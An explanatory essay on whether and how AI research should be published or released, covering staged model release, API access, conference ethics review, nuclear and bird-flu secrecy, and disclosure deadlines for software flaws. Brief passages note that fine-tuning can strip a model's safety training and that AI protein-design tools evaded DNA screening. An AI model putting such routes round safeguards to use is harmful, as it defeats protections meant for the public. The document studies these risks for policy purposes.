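# Restricting the publication and release of research: the upstream–downstream model and its alternatives

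## The traditional order: research first, consequences later

Scientists have traditionally published their results on scientific grounds alone and left other people to deal with the consequences. This order is usually compared to a river. Research happens upstream, and companies, courts and governments deal with use, harm and regulation later, downstream. Risk-based controls on publication and release disrupt this upstream–downstream model because they make what happens in society a reason for researchers to share, delay or withhold their work.

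One such disturbance came in 2019 from OpenAI, then a non-profit artificial intelligence (AI) research laboratory. It had trained GPT-2, a program that learned from a large body of text to predict the next word and could therefore write fairly coherent articles. OpenAI's staff feared that GPT-2 would be used to produce large amounts of fake text, so they released a weak version first and made the release of stronger ones depend on how people used that version. Shevlane argues in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, that this upended the upstream–downstream metaphor, because the release of the research now came downstream of effects already visible in the world.

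### Bush, Merton and Polanyi

No single author set down the order that OpenAI reversed, but three texts from the middle of the twentieth century contain most of it.

In July 1945, Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer who ran the US government's wartime research office, sent the President a plan for peacetime research. In *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945), he argued that new products and industries grow out of new principles, which come from basic research, or what he called "scientific capital". He thought the country could no longer rely on Europe for this, and that industry was unlikely to supply it because firms and government departments mostly applied existing knowledge. He therefore wanted public money for universities and research institutes, through a new agency that would let them decide the method and scope of their research. He expected this to benefit health, employment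 and defence.

Bush accepted some limits on the release of knowledge. In the letter requesting the report, which the US National Science Foundation, NSF (2023), reprints with it, President Roosevelt first asked how to make wartime findings known to the world in a way "consistent with military security". Bush proposed that a board of Army, Navy and civilian scientific members choose what to publish. He thought some information would have to stay secret, but most should be released as soon as there was reason to believe that the enemy could not use it against the United States in that war. The best-known statement of the model therefore contains a small, risk-based control on release. But Bush confined this control to the wartime backlog, most of which he regarded as applications of science and not basic research, and he treated secrecy, rather than publication, as needing justification.

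Three years earlier, the sociologist Robert Merton had described the same order in terms of the norms scientists hold one another to. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) lists four: judging claims by impersonal criteria, disinterestedness, organised scepticism, and "communism", by which Merton meant common ownership of findings. Under common ownership, a discoverer's only property right is recognition. Boyle's law carries his name, for example, but that gives him no say in how others use it. Secrecy is the opposite of this norm, and Merton observed that scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when the discoverer has no ulterior motive. His example was Henry Cavendish, who kept important findings to himself. Aldous Huxley admired Cavendish as a genius but still thought him selfish.

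None of Merton's four norms addresses harm to outsiders. After the war he added a footnote saying that Hiroshima had jarred many more scientists into awareness of the social consequences of their work, but he did not change the norms.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi offered a theory of why this can work with nobody in charge. *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) likens the scientific community to a body politic that runs on something close to market principles, with each scientist adjusting to what the others have achieved so far. It gives the example of a group trying to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. They do best if they all work in sight of one another, each responding to the latest piece. If that is right, withholding a result does more harm than the loss of that result alone, because everyone else goes on fitting pieces to an out-of-date picture.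 Polanyi also held that science owes society no special duty beyond the pursuit of truth, and that scientists can pursue truth only if they are free from outside direction.

### What the order does in practice

AI research before 2019 is a fair example of this arrangement. Authors sent a paper of about eight pages to a conference such as NeurIPS, the most prestigious in the field. Reviewers judged its scientific merit, and accepted papers went online. Authors often posted their code as well, which Shevlane compares to a biologist's lab notebook because colleagues need it to repeat the experiment. Merton attributed the rarity of scientific fraud to this kind of scrutiny by fellow experts, and saw no satisfactory evidence that scientists were unusually virtuous.

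Publishing also helps researchers' careers. Employers who advertise for AI researchers often ask for first-author papers at specific conferences, and company laboratories sometimes consider publication lists when deciding on promotions.

Once a paper is published, its authors can insist on a citation, but they cannot stop anyone from applying its ideas. Authors who want more control need some other means, such as a patent, and few in AI pursue one. Buyers and sellers then decide how the ideas are used. Eventually legislators may also step in, and they generally regulate the sale or use of a technology rather than its creation.

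Shevlane draws a less flattering conclusion from the same facts. Because the work "belongs to the literature" and arrives in thousands of small instalments, nobody can easily trace a given capability to a given paper, and researchers need never find out what people did with their work. On this reading, the openness that looks like accountability also helps researchers distance themselves from responsibility. His interviewees were volunteers and, by his own estimate, probably more interested in risk than most of their colleagues, so they are weak evidence of what AI researchers generally think (many seem to regard the uses of their work as somebody else's concern). But his argument about papers follows from how the field publishes and doesn't depend on anyone's opinions.

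### A doubtful description

Innovation scholars call the descriptive part of this view the linear model, in which basic research leads to applied research, then to development, then to products. They were criticizing it long before concerns about language models arose.

The political scientist Donald Stokes challenged the definition of basic research. In *Completing the Bush Model*, he found much of Bush's vision in two aphorisms, one of which is that scientists perform basic research without thought of practical ends. Stokes noted that this sounds like a definition and that many people have wanted to treat it as one. But that definition makes Louis Pasteur's work hard to classify, because he helped to found microbiology while working on the practical problems of fermentation and disease. Stokes's 1997 book, *Pasteur's Quadrant*, replaced the single line from basic to applied research with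 two separate questions, whether a project seeks fundamental understanding and whether it aims at use, and allowed the answer to both to be yes. Much of machine learning has both aims, as Pasteur's work did. Shevlane describes the field's guiding question as how to build better AI systems, and it is hard to see how anyone could pursue that without thought of practical ends.

The engineer Stephen Kline and the economist Nathan Rosenberg disputed the idea that innovation flows in one direction, from research to use. In their 1986 "chain-linked" model, an innovation typically starts from a perceived market or a new design, and information flows back from users and production at every step. Firms draw first on existing knowledge and turn to research when that knowledge is not enough. Research is still important in this model, but it does not have to come first.

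Historians have asked whether the linear model was ever more than a target for critics. David Edgerton argued in 2004 that it "did not exist", or at least that its critics had done more than anyone else to define it. Two years later, Benoît Godin traced the full sequence to industrialists, economists and the compilers of research statistics, rather than to Bush, who never set out the stages one by one. American policy did not follow Bush's plan either. Gil (2024), writing in *Connected Horizons* as chair of the National Science Board, notes that Congress debated the proposal for five years. In the meantime, the National Institutes of Health had added its programme of outside grants and the Navy had built partnerships with universities, so the foundation that opened was much smaller than the one Bush had imagined.

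These are strong criticisms of the upstream–downstream model as a description of how innovations come about. They settle less about publication than they might seem to, because the model also divides responsibility. Researchers are responsible for whether a result is true, and other people are responsible for how it is used. A society could keep that rule while accepting everything Kline and Rosenberg wrote. Without assuming that innovation is linear, the rule's defenders can argue that researchers are poor judges of misuse, that nobody elected them to ration knowledge, and that colleagues cannot check results that are withheld.

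Because the traditional order does not describe research accurately, it does not excuse a scientist who picks a problem because a customer wants the answer. That scientist can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen the use.

The division of responsibility depends on a gap between the finding and its use. Somebody has to turn the result into a working product, and in the meantime regulators, insurers and courts have some chance to notice and respond. AI causes trouble for this division mainly because the gap can be so small.

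### When the by-product is a working tool

A physicist who reports an optical experiment gives readers a description of it. AI researchers build the thing they study, and the best description of a trained model is the model itself. The simplest way to let colleagues confirm that it performs as claimed is to share the model file. But the same file also lets strangers run the model, adapt it and build it into a product. Shevlane writes that such systems travel with a kind of "diplomatic immunity". Scientists ask whether the results hold up and whether the paper cites the right literature, and these questions are rather poorly suited to a system that is about to reach the public.

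Computer security researchers faced the same difficulty decades ago. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program written by a graduate student, caused much disruption on the early internet. When researchers at Berkeley recovered its code, the US Department of Defense reportedly encouraged them not to publish it. The code could be used both for learning and for attacks. AI tools routinely have both uses, and they are far more general.

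That generality makes it harder to sort risky research by the older category of *dual use*. Governments have long applied the term to goods and technologies with both civilian and military applications, and biologists now apply it to research that could help people cause harm as well as prevent it. The Haber process is a textbook case, since manufacturers can turn the ammonia it produces into fertiliser or explosives. Nobody can list the main uses of a language model as they can for ammonia, because the model will translate a letter, correct grammar or compose a fake news story on request. Nearly every such model therefore counts as dual-use, so the label does little to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones.

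Still, many AI papers are theoretical, and few readers could do damage with them directly. How far the traditional order applies depends on what the researchers share.

### Five ways to share or use a model

Releasing an AI system can mean at least four different acts, though people often talk about it as one. A fifth act involves no sharing at all.

Publishing a paper makes the findings and methods known, but a reader still has to build the system. Releasing code can give the reader the program that trains the model, although running it may take many weeks and thousands of dollars or more. Releasing the weights, the numbers that training produces, removes that obstacle too. Anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model, and its makers cannot take the copy back. With access, users send requests to a model that stays on computers under its maker's control, commonly through an application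 programming interface (API), a set procedure by which one piece of software queries another. They receive the model's outputs but never a copy of it, so the maker can monitor users and cut them off. The last of the five is internal use, where a laboratory's own staff use the model.

Strictly speaking, only the paper is a publication. Providing code, weights or access is a form of release. Deployment means putting a system to practical use, which may follow any release or happen inside the laboratory before outsiders know the system exists.

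OpenAI built GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, well before publishing the research or releasing the model commercially. A staff member whom Shevlane interviewed said the model existed for a long time before the paper did. OpenAI staff explored it through an internal research interface. The paper appeared in May 2020 and the commercial API in June, but OpenAI kept the weights private.

Researchers disagreed about which of these steps was dangerous. OpenAI based its precautions on the assumption that the trained model was the hardest thing for a bad actor to recreate, since the computing would cost around $5 million by one estimate, and that the paper contained little that was new. Some researchers who feared advanced AI thought publishing the results was the more dangerous step, because OpenAI had shown every other laboratory that size alone produced impressive abilities, and so what to try next.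 The two sides could both be right, since OpenAI was concerned with misuse of one model and its critics with a faster race towards stronger ones.

The old division of responsibility holds up better for some of the five acts than for others. When readers of a paper would need millions of dollars' worth of computing to act on it, some gap between research and use remains. Releasing downloadable weights leaves almost no gap. A laboratory that sells access to its model, or uses the model itself, can't leave the consequences to someone downstream, because it is already putting the research to use.

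### Upstream and downstream in AI law

Lawyers and regulators also use "upstream" and "downstream" for positions in a supply chain. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses "upstream" for the developer of a foundation model, a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. It defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies a foundation model that somebody else developed, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller dataset). There are many downstream developers. Microsoft's service for making such changes to OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year.

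An organization can be upstream in one sense and downstream in the other. A university group that fine-tunes a published model to study it is upstream in the older sense, because it is doing research, but it is a downstream developer in the supply chain. A company that sells access to its own foundation model is upstream in the supply chain but downstream in the older sense, because it is deploying the model.

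The allocation of duties also differs, which matters more than the difference in vocabulary. The older model places duties downstream, whereas the EU AI Act places some on upstream developers. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must evaluate those models and protect them against intrusion. Williams and colleagues call it sensible to start with these developers because they generally have the resources to act, but warn that people who modify a model can undo what its maker did. Researchers have shown that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training at relatively low cost and leave most of its capabilities intact. When Shevlane was writing, the draft Act dealt mainly with companies that provide AI services and contained little about the spread of the underlying models, so European law has since moved somewhat upstream.

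### The Collingridge dilemma

Whoever has these duties faces a problem of timing, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a society can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built their work and institutions around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Shevlane goes further, claiming that people learn of a technology's impact only after wide diffusion has made that impact irreversible.

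One response to this dilemma, the upstream–downstream model, is to publish now and correct later. That is reasonable where correction works. A manufacturer can recall a car, and a regulator can withdraw a drug, but nobody can recall an AI model's weights from everyone who has downloaded them. The opposite policy is to decide before release, based on a forecast made when people know least. If they block the release, they may never find out whether the forecast was accurate.

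In Shevlane's view, OpenAI was trying to avoid the dilemma in 2019 by learning about GPT-2's effects faster while slowing its irreversible spread. The plan could work only until another group released an equivalent model, and OpenAI had no authority to stop one from doing so.

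## The parts of a risk-based control on sharing research

OpenAI could decide when to release GPT-2 only because, for some months, nobody else had it. When a conference rejects a paper on ethical grounds, its power comes instead from authors wanting to publish there. To compare such arrangements, Shevlane borrows a concept from Stephen Hilgartner, a scholar of science and society at Cornell University who followed the Human Genome Project from the late 1980s until 2003.

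Hilgartner's *knowledge-control regime* is a partly social, partly technical arrangement that sorts people, places and things into categories and so "allocates entitlements and burdens pertaining to knowledge". Examples include patents, military classification, Creative Commons licences and the rule that therapists keep their patients' secrets. Law supports some of these regimes and custom supports others.

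Hilgartner uses the work of the legal philosopher Wesley Hohfeld to distinguish the different kinds of entitlement. If a scientist has a right to see the data behind an experiment, the experimenters have a duty to provide it. Experimenters may instead be free to keep or share the data as they like, in which case nobody else has a right to interfere. AI laboratories had this freedom over their models in 2019. No rule required them to share, although colleagues expected it and holding back could damage a laboratory's reputation.

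Genome researchers had less freedom. *Reordering life* (Garcia Sancho Sanchez, 2018), a review of Hilgartner's book, describes two of their agreements. The Bermuda Principles of 1996 required sequencing centres to put their data in the public domain immediately, in practice within 24 hours. The Fort Lauderdale Agreement of 2003 gave the centres, in return, the first right to publish on the data they had contributed. Both agreements spread knowledge widely but divided the benefits differently.

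Open publication is therefore also a regime, but risk to society is not a factor in it. Shevlane asks what happens when somebody adds that risk as a factor.

### Two inputs and a decision

Shevlane interviewed 37 people in 42 interviews between 2019 and 2021, and also drew on thousands of tweets and many public documents. This evidence covers three linked episodes: the staged release of GPT-2, the interface to GPT-3, and the ethics review that the NeurIPS conference introduced in 2020. Some people took part in more than one episode, and OpenAI applied lessons from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so Shevlane treats the three as a single case. He does not claim that his findings hold for other sciences. Agreement among these episodes is weaker support for a finding than agreement among three unrelated cases would be.

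He found the same structure in each, in which someone has to make a decision that depends on two things. The first is the *basis for control*, which is the source of the decision-maker's power. It determines what the decision is about (the *object*) and which answers are possible (the *range of decisions*). The second is *risk knowledge*, which is what the decision-maker knows about the harm that sharing may do.

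The range of release options can in principle be wide, but most controllers can use only part of it. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divide the options into what researchers share, when they share it and with whom. They note that most AI researchers choose a less than fully open option on at least one of these, usually for practical or commercial reasons.

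These regimes differ from something like patent law in their need for risk knowledge. A patent office applies fairly settled standards to each invention. The people deciding about GPT-2 did not know what the risks were, so they had to arrange for evidence to be gathered as they went. Shevlane had expected to write a study of secrecy, but found that most of the activity went into producing more knowledge. He explains this, half cynically, by saying that secrecy is rarely in researchers' interests, so they prefer to respond to a danger by doing more research.

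A regime can also respond to risk without weighing each case. The Manhattan Project classified everything, and officials began only after the war to consider what they could safely tell the public.

### One project under two controls

Suppose a company laboratory trains a model that writes persuasive letters tailored to each reader, and writes a paper about it. The company's basis for control is that it alone has the weights. The object of control is the model, and the range of decisions includes releasing it now, releasing a weaker version first, offering access through an interface, or waiting. To gain risk knowledge, staff might test whether readers can distinguish the letters from human ones, watch online forums for signs that fraudsters are interested, and invite outside academics to study the model.

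The company then submits the paper to a conference. The object of control is now the text of the paper, and the organisers' basis for control is peer review. They can accept the paper, ask for changes or reject it, relying on the authors' own reflections and the judgement of ethics reviewers. They have no control over weights the company has already posted on its website. If a rival posts an equivalent model the following week, the company loses most of its control, but the conference's control over the paper is unaffected.

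Shevlane compares his three episodes along these lines:

| | Staged release | Interface access | Conference ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep a capability from people who would misuse it | Keep a capability from people who would misuse it | Make researchers take more responsibility, and influence the message of their papers |
| Basis for control | Being ahead of other laboratories | Being ahead, and running the servers | Peer review |
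| Object | Versions of a model, by size | Applications that customers build | The wording of papers |
| Range of decisions | When to release the next version | Approve, alter or end an application | Accept, request revisions or, rarely, reject |
| Risk knowledge | Indirect signs of misuse; academic studies | Direct monitoring of use; academic studies | Authors' reflections; ethics reviewers |

The conference system has the widest reach, since most AI research papers pass through it. But organisers would struggle to keep the field's support if they rejected many papers as too risky. OpenAI's interface covered only the company's own models, but OpenAI could withdraw access after granting it. Shevlane judged that industrial laboratories' power over their own staff was the strongest control on publication in the field. One interviewee said that a company paying a researcher $200,000 a year can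 reasonably ask for some restraint.

### Starting from what is controllable

In each column of the table, the risk suits the object and the available decisions suit the risk. Shevlane thinks this neat fit is somewhat misleading. He found that people mostly asked what they could control in practice and then identified the risks that fitted, instead of starting, as one might expect, by ranking the dangers, finding out which research outputs cause them, and then looking for a way to control those outputs.

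Surveillance is his clearest example. A large share of AI research contributes indirectly to surveillance technology. NeurIPS could do nothing about that, but it could change how authors wrote, so the issue was reduced to a late keyword search for "surveillance" among the accepted papers. Similarly, some OpenAI staff feared that future AI could threaten humanity's survival, but the GPT-2 release dealt with fake text. Opponents of control also reasoned from what was feasible. They spent less effort arguing that AI was harmless than that nobody could restrict it, because other groups would build the same models anyway.

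This claim is hard to test on Shevlane's evidence alone. OpenAI restricted GPT-2's weights, which were the easiest part for it to control and plausibly the hardest for a bad actor to make, so a laboratory that had ranked the risks impartially might well have done the same. Cases in which people worried about something they could not easily control are more informative.

OpenAI's staff discussed the worry that its 2020 papers on larger models would speed up the field, and delayed them for several months before publishing. This is a counterexample to the claim that people fail to notice risks that do not suit their usual controls. It is consistent with a weaker claim, that people notice such risks but seldom act on them for long.

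Nuclear physics is harder to reconcile with Shevlane's claim. Leo Szilard, who had the idea of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, urged other physicists not to publish on the subject, but he had no authority over them until the US government created it later. In biology, too, concern about terrorism led the government to set up an advisory board on biosecurity, which it later used in a dispute over influenza research. In both cases, concern about the risk came before the means of control. Both also involved a state, whereas governments largely stayed out of AI publication during the years Shevlane studied. His claim may therefore describe what private bodies do when they cannot create new powers for themselves.

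AI companies have since adopted safety frameworks that start from dangerous capabilities. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each define thresholds beyond which a model needs extra safeguards or must not be deployed. These frameworks come closer to putting the risk first, although each company still controls only its own models.

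### Is a uniform delay just as rational?

Shevlane concludes from his claim that case-by-case control is arguably no more rational than a blanket policy. He suggests that delaying all of a laboratory's papers by a year might better match how AI risk builds up.

How well a risk-based control works depends on how the danger is distributed across papers. Suppose three of the 100 papers a laboratory writes each year carry nearly all the danger, and reviewers can spot two of them. Holding back those two achieves much of what a uniform delay would, and the other 98 can be released without delay. If instead every paper adds a hundredth of the danger, reviewers will find none worth stopping, and only a uniform delay has any effect.

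Shevlane has a good argument that general AI capabilities accumulate in the second way, but it is weaker for a finished model that strangers can download and misuse the same day. A uniform delay would also hold back work on defences, and he does not estimate by how much. Controllers chose their list of risks for convenience, but they may still judge well among the items on it. Shevlane shows that selective control leaves out important risks. This is a reason to add to it, perhaps with a delay, but not to treat its judgements as arbitrary.

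### Whether publishing helps attackers or defenders

Case-by-case control needs some way of estimating harm, and publishing research can both cause harm and prevent it. A paper on imitating voices helps fraudsters, and it may also help banks catch them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains what the net effect depends on. In international relations, "offence–defence balance" means the relative ease of attacking and defending, and the paper applies this idea to individual pieces of knowledge.

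They were responding to the argument over GPT-2, in which both sides borrowed heavily from computer security. Researchers in that field commonly warn a software maker about a flaw before publishing it, and many believe that publication makes everyone safer. Comparing a flaw that a software maker can patch with a model that writes persuasive text helps show whether AI researchers can expect the same result.

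Publication does little harm if attackers would discover the knowledge themselves or get it from one another anyway. This is often true of software flaws, which are in constant supply and normally easier to find than a new scientific result. For the text model, it depends on the attacker. A state propaganda agency may employ people who could build one, but many other wrongdoers don't, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging the whole group by its most capable members. They exclude the popular argument that another laboratory will soon publish the same thing, because they want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make.

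Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Ready-made code for exploiting a flaw may require almost no skill, while a paper about a text model is of little use to someone without money and expertise. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". This zone is different for each part of a release. A new insight helps strong research groups that had narrowly missed it, code helps less skilled groups, and weights help people who could not afford to train the model. Attackers can also use knowledge meant for defence. For example, a forger can use a published detector to learn how to avoid detection.

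Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge. A software maker is often unaware of a particular flaw among the many in its product, so a warning is valuable. But the danger of a machine that writes persuasive text is fairly obvious without a warning. Those likely to defend against it include companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and could probably work out the technique themselves.

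When defenders do learn something new, they have to understand it and assign people to work on a remedy. Publicly disclosing a flaw in a product gives the maker a strong reason to fix it. Publishing a text model may lead researchers to work on detecting machine-written text, but it may not. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that incentives in AI security currently favour papers on attacks over papers on defences. If so, publicising a risk could produce more attacks without a matching effort on protection.

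Software flaws and persuasive text differ most in how they can be remedied. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes a flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Persuasive text exploits how people ordinarily read and trust one another. Detectors may help, but when a University of Washington team used one to filter the output of its fake-news generator, Grover, the articles that got through were harder to catch unless the detector trained on many of them. Warning the public is easy, but readers who become more suspicious may also stop believing true reports.

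Some physical weaknesses are equally hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the lock system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible for publishing the method. In nuclear engineering, research can help attackers far more than defenders, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

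Finally, the greater the possible harm, the larger the effect of publication, whether it improves or reduces security. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than it does in computer security.

### Where the framework gives no answer

The framework is a list of unweighted questions, so it does not settle whether attackers or defenders gain more when publication would help both somewhat. It deals mainly with deliberate misuse and leaves aside slower effects such as unemployment or military instability. It also excludes the non-security benefits of publication, including economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that research that fares badly under the framework might therefore still deserve publication. The framework also does not count the power that restricted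 release could give to a few wealthy research groups and nations, a drawback that Whittlestone and Ovadya stress.

The result of a risk assessment can also depend on how much it covers. Some critics thought GPT-2 was harmless because users could not easily direct what it wrote, but later research began to remove that limitation. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging the family of models likely to follow from a paper. This partly answers the objection that risk accumulates across papers. But forecasts become less reliable as the family grows, and almost any line of research on a general-purpose technology will eventually lead to something harmful.

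Researchers reason this way about their own work. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) studies how people can influence the sources that AI search tools cite. Its researchers published their measurements partly because manipulators could already buy the know-how, but withheld the templates for generating content. Their wish to publish the paper may have influenced this assessment.

### Newer models of the same problem

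The patchable flaw has become a weaker example since 2020. Landolt and colleagues argue that delayed disclosure works only if attackers don't already know the flaw, the maker patches it before anyone else finds it, and users have time to install the published patch before attackers can turn it back into an attack. AI is weakening all three conditions. Turning a patch into an attack, for instance, used to take days or weeks and now takes hours.

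One study models the contest between attackers and defenders as a race in which attackers have fewer steps. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, build a patch, test it, ship it and then wait about nine weeks for full coverage. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and defenders were hardly better off. When only defenders had the stronger model, the frequency was 0.26. So a release that gives both sides the same model can still favour attackers. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla reportedly used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before public release.

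These figures should be read with caution because Landolt and colleagues had no direct measurements of how much each AI system helps. They instead used estimates from a panel of five "experts", all played by GPT-5.1. They also assumed that attackers could not obtain an equivalent model during the defenders' head start.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, drops that assumption. Commey assumes that each group obtains an adequate substitute for a withheld model at a constant rate, λ, so the probability that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). Immediate release therefore adds *q*e^(−λt) to the group's expected capability at that point, where *q* is the model's usefulness to the group. If *q* is 1 for everyone, and attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, then after one year release has added about 0.82 to the attackers' expected capability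 and 0.22 to the defenders'. Swapping the two rates swaps these gains. Casual wrongdoers with almost no route to a substitute gain nearly the full *q* in either case.

Commey's rates include releases by competitors, which Shevlane and Dafoe exclude. Commey's approach can therefore be used to estimate what a single release would change, while Shevlane and Dafoe's helps decide what rule the field should follow. A laboratory could find that withholding its model achieves nothing because competitors will release theirs, and still want every laboratory to withhold.

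By the same method, a one-year head start works only about 11 per cent of the time if defenders deploy protection at a rate of 0.5 a year and attackers find substitutes at a rate of 4 a year.

Commey also compared four policies, ranging from controlled access to open weights with minimal restrictions, across 2,048 combinations of assumed inputs, and each policy was best in some of them. Open weights with safeguards came first in 44 per cent of the combinations and controlled access in 18 per cent, but the share for controlled access rose to 32 per cent when Commey widened the assumed ranges. These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. To apply Commey's model to an actual release, a reviewer would first have to estimate how soon each group could find a substitute and how quickly defenders would use the released model.

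## Review before publication: delay, redaction and tiered access

A reviewer who decides whether a paper is safe to publish has to predict what strangers will do with it, because they have not read it yet and there is no use or misuse to observe. The reviewer can improve this prediction by checking the method, asking experts and recalling what followed similar papers.

In March 2019, a few weeks after OpenAI held back GPT-2, a group of AI researchers practised reviewing research before publication at a dinner that OpenAI co-hosted. They acted as the review panel of an imaginary company that had made a breakthrough, such as far more realistic synthetic video, and had to decide what to do with the paper, code, training data and trained model. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that delaying publication seemed more realistic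 than preventing it, since other laboratories might publish something similar within months or years. A delay is useful only if somebody prepares during it, so a panel would need to know how long a defence takes to build and whether a few organisations could put it in place.

The hosts also surveyed 20 researchers, a sample they called unscientific. Some wanted openness in almost all cases, some thought review before publication might be useful, and some preferred sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that if the field restricts publication, every organisation should follow the same rules.

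Physicists, biologists and security researchers have tried most of these options on real papers.

### Secrecy over nuclear fission

Early in 1939, Leo Szilard and other physicists at Columbia University found that uranium releases neutrons when it splits. If those neutrons could split enough other nuclei, a chain reaction was possible, and perhaps a bomb. Germany was invading Czechoslovakia as they wrote up the results. Szilard pressed for secrecy, and the group agreed to send papers on fission to the *Physical Review*, which would record the date it received each one but delay printing it, so that authors could keep their claim to have been first without making their findings public.

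The researchers decided which of their own results to withhold. Their evidence was good for a forecast of this kind, because they had measured the neutrons and knew which government they feared. But the scheme failed when a French team that had not joined it published the key result in *Nature*.

A second attempt, which lasted longer, began in 1940, when American journals started referring papers on fission to a committee of scientists who could hold them back. But in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

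After the war, Congress replaced these voluntary arrangements with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which a broad class of information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, describes this "born secret" policy in its work on how AI researchers should publish. Officials release information only after a formal evaluation. The government therefore doesn't have to show that a particular paper would do harm before restricting it, but the rule also restricts harmless work.

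Some commentators doubt that the policy is constitutional. In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to block a magazine article on how hydrogen bombs work, although its author had no access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on the question.

Blanket secrecy suits a field where the state employs many of the experts and controls the scarce materials. It would be much harder to impose on AI researchers, who work for universities and companies in many countries.

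### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two groups altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for humans in influenza research. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent its paper to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to examine both.

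In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It based this recommendation solely on the manuscripts and its members' expertise. The board could only advise, since the authors and editors would decide what to publish.

Health officials and vaccine researchers had good reasons to want the redacted details, so somebody would have to decide which of them should get access. No institution existed to do this, and US officials found it hard to create one, partly because export-control and freedom-of-information laws made it difficult to give a paper to some people and not to others.

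A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the board read revised manuscripts, heard new evidence and reversed itself. It voted unanimously in favour of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favour of Fouchier's. The majority thought the papers gave less immediate help to an attacker than they had feared, and that the details could help officials watch for dangerous strains in nature. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

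The board's reversal within about four months is weak evidence that review failed. Nobody had used or misused the results in between, but the members had learned more about the experiments and about who would benefit from them, and a panel should be able to change its mind. The 12–6 vote is more troubling, because experts who had the same evidence, and plenty of time by the standards of a journal, still disagreed about whether publication was safe.

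The review also came late, after Fouchier had described his findings at a scientific meeting, so the board could only consider withholding the method. Many biologists concluded that somebody should have weighed the risk before the experiments began. The episode did not settle the question for the field. The Partnership on AI notes that a journal published a paper in 2018 on making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, despite objections from microbiologists who feared it could help someone bring smallpox back.

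### Deadlines for software flaws

Security researchers mostly avoid the question of whether to publish. In *coordinated disclosure*, they warn a program's maker about a flaw and set a date on which they will make it public. The researcher who found the flaw makes the decision, and the evidence is unusually firm because they can demonstrate the flaw and then check whether the maker's repair works.

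Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for flaws, gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before the team publishes the technical details. If the maker releases a fix in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install it. The deadline falls to seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles flaws reported by many different people, normally allows 45 days. The fixed date prevents the maker from suppressing the report.

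Faster attackers are a reason to shorten these periods. But AI also produces more reports, so the people who maintain a program may need longer to deal with them.

In July 2025, Project Zero kept its 90-day deadline but began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. It withholds the technical details. The early notice is meant for companies that build the affected software into their own products and often pass on a repair weeks after the original maker has written it. OpenAI's June 2025 policy on flaws that its AI systems find in other people's software sets no fixed deadline by default, because OpenAI expected such systems to find more flaws, and more complicated ones, that would take longer to repair.

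This practice is difficult to copy for most AI research because there is often nobody to notify. The Partnership on AI gives the example of realistic fake video, which exploits human vision rather than a product that a company maintains. A researcher could warn people who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to do this work, and checking the claims takes effort and invites complaints about gatekeeping. Looking for the right people may also reveal that the technique exists.

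### Tiered access to a paper on DNA screening

In one recent case, AI researchers notified the companies affected by their findings before publishing. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for anything dangerous. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann and 11 colleagues reported that AI protein design tools could produce thousands of altered versions of harmful proteins that this software missed. *The Paraphrase Project* describes how they had worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test and improve the software, and updated versions were in use by the time the paper appeared.

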